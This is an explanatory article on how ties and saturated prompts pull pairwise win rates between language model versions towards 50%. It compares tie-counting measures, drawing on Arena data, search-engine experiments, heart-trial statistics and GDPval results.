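# How saturated prompts and ties distort pairwise win rates between model versions

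## What is a pairwise win rate, and when is a prompt saturated?

A pairwise win rate measures how often one language model gives a better answer than another. An evaluator sends the same prompt to both models, shows the two answers to a judge, and counts how often the judge prefers each model. Developers use it to compare a new version of a model with the previous one, and public leaderboards use it to rank models from many companies.

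Pairwise win rates become less informative as models improve. When both versions already answer a prompt well, the judge has no clear reason to prefer either answer, so the comparison ends in a tie or a more or less arbitrary pick. Enough prompts like that pull the win rate towards 50%, even if one version is far better on all the others.

### How a comparison runs

A pairwise comparison is a judgement, by a person or another language model, of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The evaluator hides which version wrote which answer and randomises their order, because judges can favour a position. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) lists position effects among the biases that distort pairwise results. Randomising the order spreads this bias evenly over both versions, though it does not remove it from any single vote. The judge votes for A, for B, for "tie" or, in many set-ups,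 for "both bad". Below, "tie" covers every comparison in which the judge states no preference, including "both bad". A comparison in which the judge prefers one answer is decisive.

The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a public website that researchers at Berkeley, Stanford and San Diego opened in April 2023. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Visitors write their own prompts, and two anonymous models answer side by side. According to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a visitor who cannot choose between them can keep chatting until a winner emerges, or press "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names after the vote, and according to LMArena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the reveal count towards the ranking.

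The site then draws two new models, even if the visitor stays in the same chat. According to LMArena (2025), in notes to a release of 140,000 conversations, both new models receive the winning answer as context after a decisive vote. After a tie, each receives the earlier answer from its own side of the screen, so the two models are no longer answering strictly the same input. About 70% of votes are the first in their session, which limits the effect.

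Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers may enter unreleased versions on the site under anonymous labels, and Arena privately shares the results with them after at least 1,000 votes. Developers also run their own comparisons. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports that users preferred the new model to the previous one 64.78% of the time in two weeks of blind comparisons on live traffic. In Anthropic's early testing, users of its programming tool, Claude Code, preferred Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 4.5 roughly 70% of the time.

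### Why compare answers instead of scoring them?

Many requests have no answer key. A developer can test a program, but no reference text shows which of two condolence letters is better. Scoring each answer separately is unreliable. Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise comparisons because they saw no way to get a large crowd of voters to apply the same grading standard.

Model judges have trouble with scores too. Sood reanalysed 480 answers that a small model had scored, using a stronger model's labels as the reference. The small model gave exactly 0.85 to 61% of the answers, and its scores correlated only moderately with the reference (0.39). But when it gave two answers different scores, the better answer got the higher score 73.6% of the time. That figure comes from pairing the same 480 answers with each other repeatedly, so it describes only this sample.

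*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides better evidence, from Chatbot Arena votes on models whose versions never changed. From January to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.91 percentage points a month, which means voters became harder to please. The stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend over the same months, so voters had not changed their minds about which model was better.

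A win rate doesn't measure whether either answer is good enough. A version can win 60% of comparisons whether both versions are excellent or both are useless. Sood calls win rates insufficient on their own where the evaluator needs absolute guarantees or safety thresholds. From the Arena votes, Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of comparisons at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end. Chen and colleagues propose asking the judge each time for a forced choice, in which the judge must name a winner, and a separate verdict on whether the answers are acceptable.

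### From 100 votes to a win rate

Suppose a developer runs 100 prompts through an old and a new version of an assistant, and a judge votes once on each pair of answers. The judge prefers the new version 35 times and the old version 15 times, and states no preference 50 times.

The half-tie win rate, W, gives each version half a win for every tie:

W = (wins + ½ × ties) / all comparisons = (35 + 25) / 100 = 60%

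The decisive win rate, p, leaves the ties out:

p = wins / (wins + losses) = 35 / 50 = 70%

Both W and p are in regular use. Sood defines the win rate as W. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which people play two browser games built by coding agents and vote for the better one, also counts ties and "both bad" votes as half a win for each side. It separately reports the plain share of comparisons won, which here would be 35%. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) discards ties and uses p. The same 100 votes can therefore give 35%, 60% or 70%, so a published win rate means little without the rule for ties. xAI's announcement doesn't include its rule, so its 64.78% could be W or p.

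Now suppose that someone could look behind the votes and sort the prompts. A saturated prompt is one that both versions already handle so well that no relevant difference in quality remains. The saturated share, s, is the fraction of such prompts in the test set. In the invented set it is 60%:

| Prompts | New preferred | Old preferred | Tie | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saturated | 8 | 8 | 44 | 60 |
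| Other | 27 | 7 | 6 | 40 |
| All | 35 | 15 | 50 | 100 |

On the other 40 prompts, the new version has a W of 75% and a p of 79%. Including the 60 saturated prompts lowers these figures to 60% and 70%.

The developer sees only the bottom row and cannot determine s from it. Using the 50% tie rate as an estimate of s introduces two opposite errors. It misses 16 saturated prompts on which the judge picked a winner anyway, perhaps for a friendlier opening line, and it includes six ties on prompts that were not saturated.

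### Why a judge declares a tie

The 44 ties on saturated prompts happened because both answers were good. For example, both versions answer Canberra when asked for the capital of Australia. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, looked for this pattern in Arena data by having GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on prompts with the lowest difficulty rating, and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. These increases are modest, so easy questions explain some ties but leave many unexplained.

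Three of the six remaining ties in the invented set are between two bad answers, such as two incorrect proofs. These prompts are the opposite of saturated, because a better version could still win every one of them. W counts each as half a win, just as it does the Canberra question.

In two more ties, the answers differed but the judge liked them equally. For example, one travel plan was cheaper and the other was less rushed. A different judge might well have preferred one. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students fact-check and re-judge a sample of Arena comparisons, and two of these experts disagreed on 10 to 20% of them, mostly on prompts with no single right answer. A tie on such a prompt is poor evidence of saturation, because the versions gave different answers and some users will care which one they get.

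In the last case, the judge missed an error in one answer. This probably happens often. In the same re-judging exercise, ordinary voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo 76.3% of the time, while the two experts preferred it 82.5% and 89.4% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of this gap to voters making mistakes and overlooking factual errors.

When a model is the judge, the format of the question can also hide differences between answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares two ways of judging the same pairs of answers. When the judge scored each answer separately, 59.8% of pairs tied. When it compared the two answers directly, only 3.9% tied, and its effective accuracy rose from 60.5% to 80.6%, where guessing would score 50%. Most of the ties in the separate scores therefore came from a coarse scoring scale and hid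 a real difference between the answers.

Of these four situations only "both bad" has its own button. In a log of votes the other three look identical.

### Saturated for whom?

A prompt is never saturated by itself. It is saturated for a particular pair of versions and a particular judge.

Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% on programming games in Python and 53.3% on film recommendations, so the film prompts were close to useless for telling these two models apart. A small comparison by Sood suggests that they would not be useless for every pair. One judge, which scored each response separately, tied on 12 of 14 prompts when the opponent was a near copy of the base model, and on 2 of 20 when the opponent was deliberately unhelpful. The samples are tiny, but the gap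 is too large to attribute to chance.

A test set can therefore be saturated for two new versions and still separate two old ones. Chess has a similar pattern. In the model that *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) fits to game results, draws are more likely when the players are closely matched, and even more likely when both are also strong.

Tang and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite, because in their Arena data the gap between two models' overall ratings was almost unrelated to how often they tied. Both findings can be right, since a rating averages over thousands of prompts, and two models from different companies can have the same rating while giving very different answers to any one prompt. Successive versions of one model often share much of their training, so they may be more like Sood's near copy than like two equally rated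 models from different companies. If so, comparisons between releases should produce more ties than leaderboard comparisons.

Whether a prompt is saturated depends just as much on the judge. A casual voter may see two good answers where an expert who checks the facts sees one good answer and one wrong one, and for that expert the prompt is not saturated. Judges' standards also change over time. LMArena lets voters decide whether two answers meet their standards, and Chen and colleagues found that returning voters became stricter. Each month, a returning voter became 1.90 percentage points more likely to reject both answers from an unchanged pair of models. These added rejections replaced decisive votes, while ordinary ties held steady, so the Arena record does not show that saturated prompts became unsaturated as standards rose. It does show that "handled well" meant something different in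 2024 than in 2023, so a list of saturated prompts drawn up by one year's judges needs to be checked against the judgments of the next year's.

### How common are ties?

Ties are common enough to matter for almost any published win rate. Tang and colleagues examined three public datasets from Arena, with 106,000 comparisons of text models, 24,000 of search assistants and 30,000 of models that read images. Roughly 30 to 40% of the votes in each were ties. Chen and colleagues' log of 1.8 million votes had a similar rate of 35.7%, made up of 18.7% "tie" and 17.0% "both are bad". The rate varies with the setting. At *RSI Arena* (2026), a four-day event held at a research conference and online, 288 of 1,291 valid votes (about 22%) named no winner.

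Not all of these ties come from saturation, since nearly half of the undecided votes in the large log are complaints about both answers. The reason for a tie does not affect W. At a tie rate of 35.7%, a version that won every decisive comparison would have a W of 82%.

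## How far do saturated prompts pull a win rate towards 50%?

The limit of 82% at a tie rate of 35.7% is one case of a general formula for how far saturated prompts pull a win rate towards 50%, given their share and the decisive win rate.

### The dilution formula

Suppose that every comparison on a saturated prompt ends in a tie, and that the judge picks a winner on every other prompt. Out of N prompts, sN are saturated. Each of these gives the new version half a win, which makes sN/2 in total. The new version wins a share p of the other (1 − s)N prompts, which adds (1 − s)pN wins. Dividing the sum by N gives

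W = s/2 + (1 − s)p

Now subtract ½ from both sides. Since ½ is the same as s/2 + (1 − s)/2, the s/2 cancels, leaving

W − ½ = (1 − s)(p − ½)

Call the distance from 50% the lead. The saturated prompts multiply the lead by 1 − s and do nothing else. For a new version that wins 70% of the decisive comparisons:

| Saturated share (s) | Lead | W |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 20 points | 70% |
| 50% | 10 points | 60% |
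| 80% | 4 points | 54% |
| 95% | 1 point | 51% |

Real votes violate both assumptions, but two versions of the formula still hold. The first replaces p with W on the unsaturated prompts, and it is exact if the votes on saturated prompts split evenly. In the invented set of 100 votes, 40% of the prompts were unsaturated and the new version's W on them was 75%, so its overall lead was 0.4 × 25 = 10 points. The second replaces s with the tie rate, and it is exact for any set of votes. In the same example, the tie rate was 50% and p was 70%, which again gives a lead of 0.5 × 20 = 10 points.

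The tie-rate form uses only numbers that the developer has. If the developer publishes W and the tie rate, readers can calculate p. But arbitrary votes on saturated prompts can pull p itself towards 50%, as they did in the invented set.

Web search engineers ran into the same arithmetic long before chatbots. Radlinski and Craswell (2010), in *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics*, tested changes to a commercial search engine by merging the old and new result lists into one page and crediting each click to the list that had supplied the result. Where both lists began with the same results, a coin toss decided which list got the credit. Those clicks behave like arbitrary votes on saturated prompts. Radlinski and Craswell then set them aside and measured the lead on the remaining searches:

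| Experiment | Searches where the click fell on a non-shared result | Lead on those | Lead overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| majorAC | 40.3% | 3.5 points | 1.4 points |
| majorBC | 36.8% | 3.2 points | 1.2 points |
| majorAB | 38.5% | 2.1 points | 0.9 points |
| minorD | 7.1% | 6.9 points | 0.6 points |
| minorE | 28.6% | −1.1 points | −0.4 points |

Multiplying the first two columns of figures gives the third to within about 0.1 point in every row.

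The multiplication goes wrong if an evaluator averages by user or by topic first. Deng and Hu (2015), in *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments*, give an example with two users of a search engine. A new feature saves one of them 100 milliseconds in one session out of two, and the other 20 milliseconds in one session out of ten. Their average savings per session are 50 and 2 milliseconds, so the mean is 26. Multiplying the average saving in affected sessions (60) by the average share of affected sessions (30%) gives only 18, because it ignores that the user with the larger share of affected sessions also saved more time in each one. Multiplying averages would likewise understate a win rate averaged over topics if the new version had improved most on the least saturated topics.

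### One win rate, many possible differences

W depends on s and p together, so it can't reveal either one alone. Here are three ways to get a W of 55%, counted over 1,000 prompts:

| s | p | New version better | New version worse | No difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 55% | 550 | 450 | 0 |
| 80% | 75% | 150 | 50 | 800 |
| 90% | 100% | 100 | 0 | 900 |

In every row, wins exceed losses by 100. For a given number of comparisons, W depends only on that difference, because its lead over 50% is half the difference divided by the number of comparisons.

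Someone deciding on a release would treat these three cases very differently. In the top row, the new version improves many answers but gives a worse one on 45% of prompts, so customers who have built products around the old version will have many complaints. A cautious developer would look for a pattern in the losses or keep the old version available. In the middle row there are 50 losses, few enough for one person to read in an afternoon. In the bottom row there is nothing to fix, and the developer only has to decide whether the gain justifies a release.

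Sood describes a W of 63% as one model beating the other about 63% of the time, which is true only if there are no ties. A model that wins 26% of comparisons and ties the other 74% also has a W of 63%.

Medical statisticians avoid this by giving the surplus its own name, the win difference. They compare treated patients with untreated ones in pairs, then subtract the percentage of losses from the percentage of wins. *The win ratio in cardiology trials* reports that 75.6% of pairs tied in EMPEROR-Preserved, a heart-failure trial, because most patients in both groups survived without being hospitalised for heart failure. The win difference was 1.9%. In the terms used here, W was about 51% and p about 54%, so ties account for only part of the small lead. Without the tie rate, the same W would also fit a treatment that won every decisive pair.

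### The ceiling

Setting p to 100% gives the highest W that any version can reach:

maximum W = 1 − s/2

The highest possible W is 75% when half the prompts are saturated, 60% at s = 80%, and 52.5% at s = 95%. If a company ships a new version only when W reaches 60%, no version can qualify once more than 80% of the prompts are saturated.

One of Radlinski and Craswell's queries sits on the ceiling. For "usps", most people clicked the US Postal Service's home page, which both rankers put first, and only 16% of searches were affected by the change. On those, every click went to the same ranker. Its overall share was 58.2%, against a ceiling of 58%. (The 0.2 comes from rounding: 9 of the 55 searches were affected, which is 16.4%.)

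The ceiling limits which tie rates and values of p could produce a published win rate. If xAI's 64.78% for Grok 4.1 is a half-tie win rate, then at most 70% of comparisons were ties, and p is between 65% and 100%. That range is wide, and it gets wider as W approaches 50%.

### Why progress seems to slow

Developers like to keep a prompt set fixed so that they can compare releases over the years. Suppose that each of three successive releases beats its predecessor in 70% of decisive comparisons, while the share of saturated prompts grows:

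| Release | s | p | W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 30% | 70% | 64% |
| Second | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Third | 70% | 70% | 56% |

On a chart of W, the lead falls from 14 points to 6, and a reader could easily conclude that the developer's progress is slowing. To hold W at 64%, the second release would have needed a p of 78% and the third a p of 97%. No release could reach a W of 64% if more than 72% of prompts were saturated.

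The chart correctly shows that the third release improves on fewer of these prompts than the first did, because fewer have room for improvement. But the test set contains no new, harder prompts to replace the saturated ones, so the chart can't show whether the developer's progress has slowed elsewhere.

Stricter judges can also pull a win rate towards 50%, even if no prompt becomes saturated. Chen and colleagues followed fourteen pairs of unchanged models through 2023 and 2024, and "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3% of all votes. Suppose the stronger model in such a pair has a p of 70% throughout, and ordinary ties stay at 18.7%, their average in the whole log. Its W then falls from 63.2% to 61.6%.

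### Ties can't reverse a lead

Ties can't make the worse version of a pair look like the better one, no matter how many there are. In W − ½ = (1 − s)(p − ½), the factor 1 − s is positive as long as at least one prompt is unsaturated, so W − ½ has the same sign as p − ½. The factor is also never greater than 1, so W is never further from 50% than p is. If every prompt is saturated, W is exactly 50%.

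The TRILUMINATE heart-valve trial shows the shrinkage in real data. Treated patients had 11,348 wins, 7,643 losses and 11,634 ties. According to *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, the ratio of wins to losses was 1.48, and adding half the ties to each side lowered it to 1.28. More ties split this way could bring the ratio closer to 1 but not below it.

The proof applies when saturated prompts produce ties or evenly split votes. It doesn't cover cases where a judge who must choose consistently prefers one version's style on those prompts, or where votes in a small sample split unevenly by chance.

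It also assumes that the prompts labelled saturated really are saturated. In the minorD experiment, engineers had changed how the search engine handled rare queries. By one of the standard relevance measures, the new ranker was much better on some rare queries and slightly worse on many frequent ones. Radlinski and Craswell found that the old ranker usually came out ahead on small samples of queries and the new one on large samples, which were big enough to include the rare cases. A pairwise win rate ignores the size of each difference. If a judge notices the many small losses, the new ranker can lose overall however big the sample is, and an evaluator who had labelled those frequent queries saturated would not see why it lost.

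### Ties can reorder models compared with a common baseline

The proof applies to one pair at a time. Developers with several candidates often compare each of them with the same baseline, and then every candidate has its own saturated share. Take two invented candidates:

| Candidate | s against the baseline | p against the baseline | W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 80% | 90% | 58% |
| Y | 40% | 65% | 59% |

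Y ranks first, although X does far better on the prompts where it differs from the baseline. X might be a light revision of the baseline that fixes one weakness, and Y might be a model trained quite differently.

Closely related models tie more often. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) sorted 1.8 million Arena votes by the models' family relationships. Two versions of one model tied in 44% of votes, and unrelated models in 35%. This is much firmer evidence than Sood's handful of near-copy comparisons. At these tie rates and a p of 70%, a new version would have a W of 61.2% against its own predecessor and 63% against an unrelated model. Bakshi and colleagues also found that decisive votes between versions were more one-sided than the models' overall ratings implied, which offsets this loss in practice.

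In the search experiments, the order of two comparisons reversed depending on which searches were counted. On all searches, majorAC had more than twice the lead of minorD (1.4 points against 0.6), but where the click fell on a non-shared result, minorD had about twice the lead of majorAC (6.9 against 3.5). The order changed because minorD affected only 7.1% of searches. This isn't quite the common-baseline case, since these were separate pairs of rankers, but the cause is the same.

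Comparing two candidates through a common baseline can also dilute the difference between them, even without ties. *Arena-Lite*, by Son, Oh and colleagues, points out that a prompt doesn't help separate two candidates if both beat the baseline or both lose to it. If the candidates get the same verdict on a share c of the prompts, the gap between their win rates is (1 − c) times the gap on the remaining prompts. This is the same dilution formula, applied to the difference between two win rates.

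Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how large c gets, using 750 prompts and 22 models, each serving as the baseline in turn. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts. With o3 as the baseline, two candidates received the same verdict on an average of 55% of prompts. Even with o3 Mini, the best baseline, the figure was 39%.

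The choice of baseline also changed the ranking. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared each baseline's ranking with the one they got from judging all pairs, using a correlation that equals 1 when two orders are identical. The correlation was 0.96 when the baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-table model, and 0.82 when it was o3. They recommend using a mediocre model as the baseline for long leaderboards and no common baseline when comparing three or fewer models.

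### Is dilution an error?

The pull towards 50% is not necessarily a distortion. If the test prompts mirror what people ask, the saturated share reflects how people use the model, and a W of 51% fairly describes a release that makes little difference to most of them. Sood defends W on roughly this ground, arguing that what matters for deployment is how the new model does on a random prompt. TechRepublic's *Sam Altman Is Already Talking About GPT-6* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August 2025 that models had "already saturated the chat use case". If he was right, win rates on everyday chat should be close to 50%.

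The heart-trial critics go further and consider the undiluted figure misleading. *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio* argues that leaving out ties exaggerates a treatment's benefit. Deng and Hu, who worked on experiments at Microsoft, prefer the diluted effect for a more practical reason. A large improvement on a small slice of traffic is often easier to achieve than a small improvement across all traffic, so a company that judged its teams only by their effect on the slice would reward the wrong work.

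This objection is correct about averages, but W doesn't measure how often users will notice a change. In the three cases with a W of 55%, the answers differed in quality on 100%, 20% and 10% of prompts, but the net benefit, 2W − 1, was 10% of prompts in each case.

The argument also depends on the prompts mirroring real use, which many test sets don't try to do. The 750 prompts that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used come from a benchmark of 500 deliberately challenging requests and 250 creative-writing ones. That mix doesn't match typical use, so the benchmark's saturated share partly reflects how its prompts were chosen. Even a perfect sample of use describes only the average user. When s is 80% and p is 75%, W is 75% for a programmer whose requests are all unsaturated, but 50% for someone who only asks for capital cities, which are saturated requests.

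Deng and Hu distinguish two purposes of an experiment, and the distinction fits this dispute well. For an "action centric" test, which is meant to determine which version is better, they recommend looking only at the cases the change could have affected, where the effect is concentrated. For a "value centric" test, which is meant to measure how much the change is worth overall, they convert the result back to the whole population.

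Ties can't reverse a lead, so W and p always give the same winner within a pair. The choice between them affects only the size of the lead and how several candidates rank. A search company that could ship only one of the two changes would help the average searcher more with majorAC, although minorD worked better in the cases where it made a difference.

Search engineers can find the affected cases by checking their logs for queries where the two systems returned different results, but according to *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity*, finding all of them can take too many resources to be practical. This is even harder with language models, because two versions will word their answers differently on almost any prompt, including prompts that both handle perfectly. A difference in output therefore doesn't show that a prompt is unsaturated.

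## How should ties be counted?

W and p always agree on which of two versions is better, but they can rank several candidates differently, and evaluators also use other measures that disagree with both. Suppose an evaluator compares two new candidates, X and Y, with the same baseline on 100 prompts each. X gets 30 wins, 10 losses and 60 ties. Y gets 45 wins, 25 losses and 30 ties.

| Measure | Formula | X | Y |
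| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-tie win rate (W) | (wins + ½ × ties) / all comparisons | 60% | 60% |
| Decisive win rate (p) | wins / (wins + losses) | 75% | 64% |
| Wins only | wins / all comparisons | 30% | 45% |
| Wins or ties | (wins + ties) / all comparisons | 90% | 75% |
| Net win rate | (wins − losses) / all comparisons | 20% | 20% |
| Win ratio | wins / losses | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Win odds | (wins + ½ × ties) / (losses + ½ × ties) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

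X leads when the evaluator drops ties or counts them as wins. Y leads when the evaluator counts only wins, and the two are equal on W. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise either candidate as better.

Several of these measures are the same quantity on different scales. The net win rate is 2W − 1 and the win odds are W / (1 − W), so both always rank candidates in the same order as W. The win ratio is p / (1 − p), so it ranks them in the same order as p. *Statistical inference with win statistics in cluster-randomized trials with hierarchical composite outcomes* (2026) makes the same distinction for medical trials: W, the net win rate and the win odds can be converted into one another, but converting any of them into the win ratio also requires the tie rate.

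### Which question does each measure answer?

The wins-only measure is the share of prompts on which users get a better answer than before. It suits a developer who has to persuade customers to pay for an upgrade. Y does better than X on this measure, with 45 improvements to X's 30.

The win-or-tie rate is the share of prompts on which users get an answer at least as good as before, which equals 100% minus the loss rate. A company that already has a working system may care most about this rate, because its customers will complain about answers that get worse. X gives a worse answer on 10 prompts and Y on 25.

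The decisive win rate, p, is how often the candidate wins when the judge has a preference. It helps an engineer check whether a change did what it was meant to do, but it doesn't measure how many prompts the change affected. A candidate with 3 wins, 1 loss and 96 ties has a p of 0.75, the same as X.

W is the chance that the candidate wins on a random prompt if a coin toss settles every tie. The net win rate is the number of prompts the candidate wins minus the number it loses, per 100 prompts. Because "no difference" is 0 rather than 50% on this scale, readers are less likely to mistake a net win rate of 20% for the share of comparisons won.

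The choice between X and Y depends on k, the harm done by a loss divided by the good done by a win. X is worth 30 − 10k and Y is worth 45 − 25k, so they are equal when k is 1 and X is better when k is higher. The net win rate sets k to 1, counting only wins sets it to 0, and counting wins or ties ranks candidates as if k were enormous. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patient records would probably choose a high k, and a novelist looking for plot ideas would probably choose a low one.

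### What happens to each measure as prompts saturate?

Suppose again that every saturated prompt ends in a tie and that the judge picks a winner on all the others. The candidate then wins a share p of the unsaturated prompts and loses a share 1 − p of them, which gives

wins only = (1 − s)p

wins or ties = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − p)

For a candidate with a p of 70%, the measures move apart as s grows:

| s | Wins only | Wins or ties | W | Net win rate | p | Decisive comparisons per 1,000 |
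| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 40% | 70% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 35% | 85% | 60% | 20% | 70% | 500 |
| 80% | 14% | 94% | 54% | 8% | 70% | 200 |
| 95% | 3.5% | 98.5% | 51% | 2% | 70% | 50 |
| 99% | 0.7% | 99.7% | 50.2% | 0.4% | 70% | 10 |

As s approaches 100%, the wins-only rate falls toward 0, the wins-or-ties rate rises toward 100%, W approaches 50%, and the win odds approach 1. At exactly 100%, p is undefined because there are no decisive comparisons to divide by.

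The wins-or-ties rate is the easiest of these to misread, because it rises towards 100% as s rises, even for a worse version. At s = 95%, a version that loses 70% of the decisive comparisons still scores 96.5%. The break-even point is 50% plus half the tie rate. At the 35.7% tie rate of the large Arena log, a version therefore needs 67.9% on wins or ties to break even, compared with 32.2% on wins only.

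The stable p in the table is also less reassuring than it looks, since it rests on fewer and fewer votes. Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Win statistics (win ratio, win odds, and net benefit)*, show the effect by running the process in reverse. They simulated 1,000 trials with 200 patients in each group, and compared every treated patient with every untreated one by who went longer without a medical event such as a death. After one month few patients had had an event, so about 84% of pairs tied. After 18 months, only about 4% did:

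| Time | Wins | Losses | Win ratio | Win odds | Net win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Month 1 | 10.2% | 6.1% | 1.67 | 1.08 | 4.1% |
| Month 6 | 41.3% | 24.9% | 1.66 | 1.40 | 16.5% |
| Month 18 | 60.0% | 36.1% | 1.66 | 1.63 | 23.9% |

The treatment worked equally well throughout, and the win ratio reflects that. But the middle 95% of the simulated win ratios ran from 0.86 to 3.54 at month 1, when 84% of comparisons were ties, and from 1.31 to 2.12 at month 18. At month 1, then, the better treatment came out behind in some of the simulated trials. A test set that saturates over several releases follows this table from bottom to top, with ties increasing and the win ratio becoming less precise.

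### The dispute over ties in medicine

Medical statisticians have argued about ties for years, and most of their arguments also apply to language models. *Generalized pairwise comparisons of prioritized outcomes in the two-sample problem* (2010) called the net win rate the "proportion in favor of treatment". Trial statisticians now usually call it the net benefit or win difference.

Pocock, Ariti and colleagues (2012), in *The win ratio*, proposed dividing wins by losses instead. In their version for heart-failure trials, statisticians match each treated patient with an untreated one at similar risk. Whichever patient dies of heart disease first loses. If that doesn't decide the pair, the first to be hospitalized for heart failure loses. If neither comparison decides it, the pair ties. Where matching is impractical, statisticians compare every treated patient with every untreated one.

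The win odds include ties, which the win ratio leaves out. Brunner (2020), in *The Success-Odds*, traces the formula to a 2006 conference paper by O'Brien and Castelloe and argues that it should replace the win ratio. In one of Brunner's examples, the first pair of treatments succeeds in 82.1% and 60% of patients. The second pair succeeds in 99% and 97%, and 96% of comparisons tie. The win ratio is 3.06 for both pairs, while the win odds are 1.57 for the first and 1.04 for the second. Brunner sees almost no difference between the treatments in the second pair, and concludes that a measure that is the same for both pairs can't be a good guide to how much a treatment helps.

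The step from 97% to 99% removes two thirds of the failures, so not everyone would call it negligible. Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, treats an improvement in accuracy from 96% to 98% as more significant than one from 76% to 78%. Calling the step negligible is also reasonable, because over a million requests it prevents 20,000 failures, while going from 60% to 82.1% prevents 221,000. The win ratio captures how much of the remaining problem a new version solves, and the win odds capture how much difference it makes overall. *Interpretational challenges of the Win Ratio in analyzing Hierarchical Composite Endpoints* (2025) compares the win ratio under heavy ties to a risk ratio when the risks are small. For example, a drug that cuts a risk from two in a million to one in a million halves it but helps almost nobody.

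Brunner also objects that a cruder measurement can increase the win ratio. In an example with six grades of outcome, 13% of comparisons tie and the win ratio is 5.69. Merging three of the grades into one raises the tie rate to 31% and the win ratio to 16.25, although no patient's health has changed. The win odds stay at 4.13, because Brunner chose the numbers so that the merger turns equal numbers of wins and losses into ties. In terms of win rates, p rises from 85% to 94% and W stays at 80.5%. Brunner warns that this invites manipulation. A developer who publishes p could raise it in the same way, by giving the judge a coarser grading scale.

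But this kind of rise in p isn't always an exaggeration. In the invented set of 100 votes at the start, the judge split 8 to 8 on saturated prompts for no good reason. If it had declared ties on those prompts, p would have risen from 70% to 79%, the correct figure for the unsaturated prompts. Whether the higher p is better depends on whether the votes that became ties reflected real differences.

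Defenders of the win ratio accept that it leaves out something important, but they would rather report a second number with it than change how it is calculated. *The win ratio in cardiology trials* recommends reporting the win difference next to the win ratio, and rejects the win odds because it "lacks insight". *Covariate Adjustment for the Win Odds* (2025) lists difficulty of interpretation among the standard arguments against the win odds. In PARTNER, a trial of a new way to replace heart valves, 11.7% of pairs tied, the win ratio was 1.87 and the win difference was 26.8%. The win ratio means that treated patients won 65% of the untied pairs, and the win difference means that wins exceeded losses by about 27 in every 100 pairs. Readers could calculate the win difference from the win odds alone (about 1.73), but they would also need the tie rate to calculate the share of untied pairs won.

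The dispute is only about how to describe an effect. Dong and colleagues show that tests based on the win ratio, the win odds and the net benefit give nearly the same statistical significance, because each one tests whether wins and losses are equally likely.

For model comparisons, reporting two numbers is better than reporting either side's preferred measure alone. The simplest way to do this is to publish the counts of wins, losses and ties, from which readers can calculate every measure in this section.

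### GDPval: adding ties to the wins

OpenAI's best-known pairwise benchmark, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), instead combines wins and ties in its headline number. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The main results cover 220 tasks, with nine comparisons per task for each model. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. The experts therefore won the other 52.4% outright, so the model was behind them however many ties there were.

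Later scores are much higher. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* gives GPT-5.2 Thinking 70.9%, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* has these results:

| Model | Wins or ties | Losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% | 18.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 32.7% |

A wins-or-ties figure gives the loss rate but not the split between wins and ties. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2 as outperforming industry professionals. With losses at 29.1%, it won more often than it lost only if fewer than about 42% of comparisons were ties. For GPT-5.5, the limit is about 70%, which is a much safer margin. The table also ranks the models only by loss rate, so GPT-5.5 Pro could have more outright wins than GPT-5.5, just as Y has more than X.

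Separating wins from ties matters enough that the public GDPval leaderboard has both a win rate and a wins-plus-ties figure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, charts the win rate by default, with wins plus ties as an option. The same model can therefore look considerably stronger in an OpenAI announcement that counts ties than on Epoch's default chart.

Even within OpenAI's publications, the labels are hard to reconcile. Patwardhan and colleagues define the win rate in their cost analysis as how often graders rate the model's work better, and report 39.0% for GPT-5. The GPT-5.2 announcement reports that GPT-5 won or tied 38.8% of the time. The two figures may come from different rounds of grading, but if graders declared more than a few ties, one of the labels is probably wrong.

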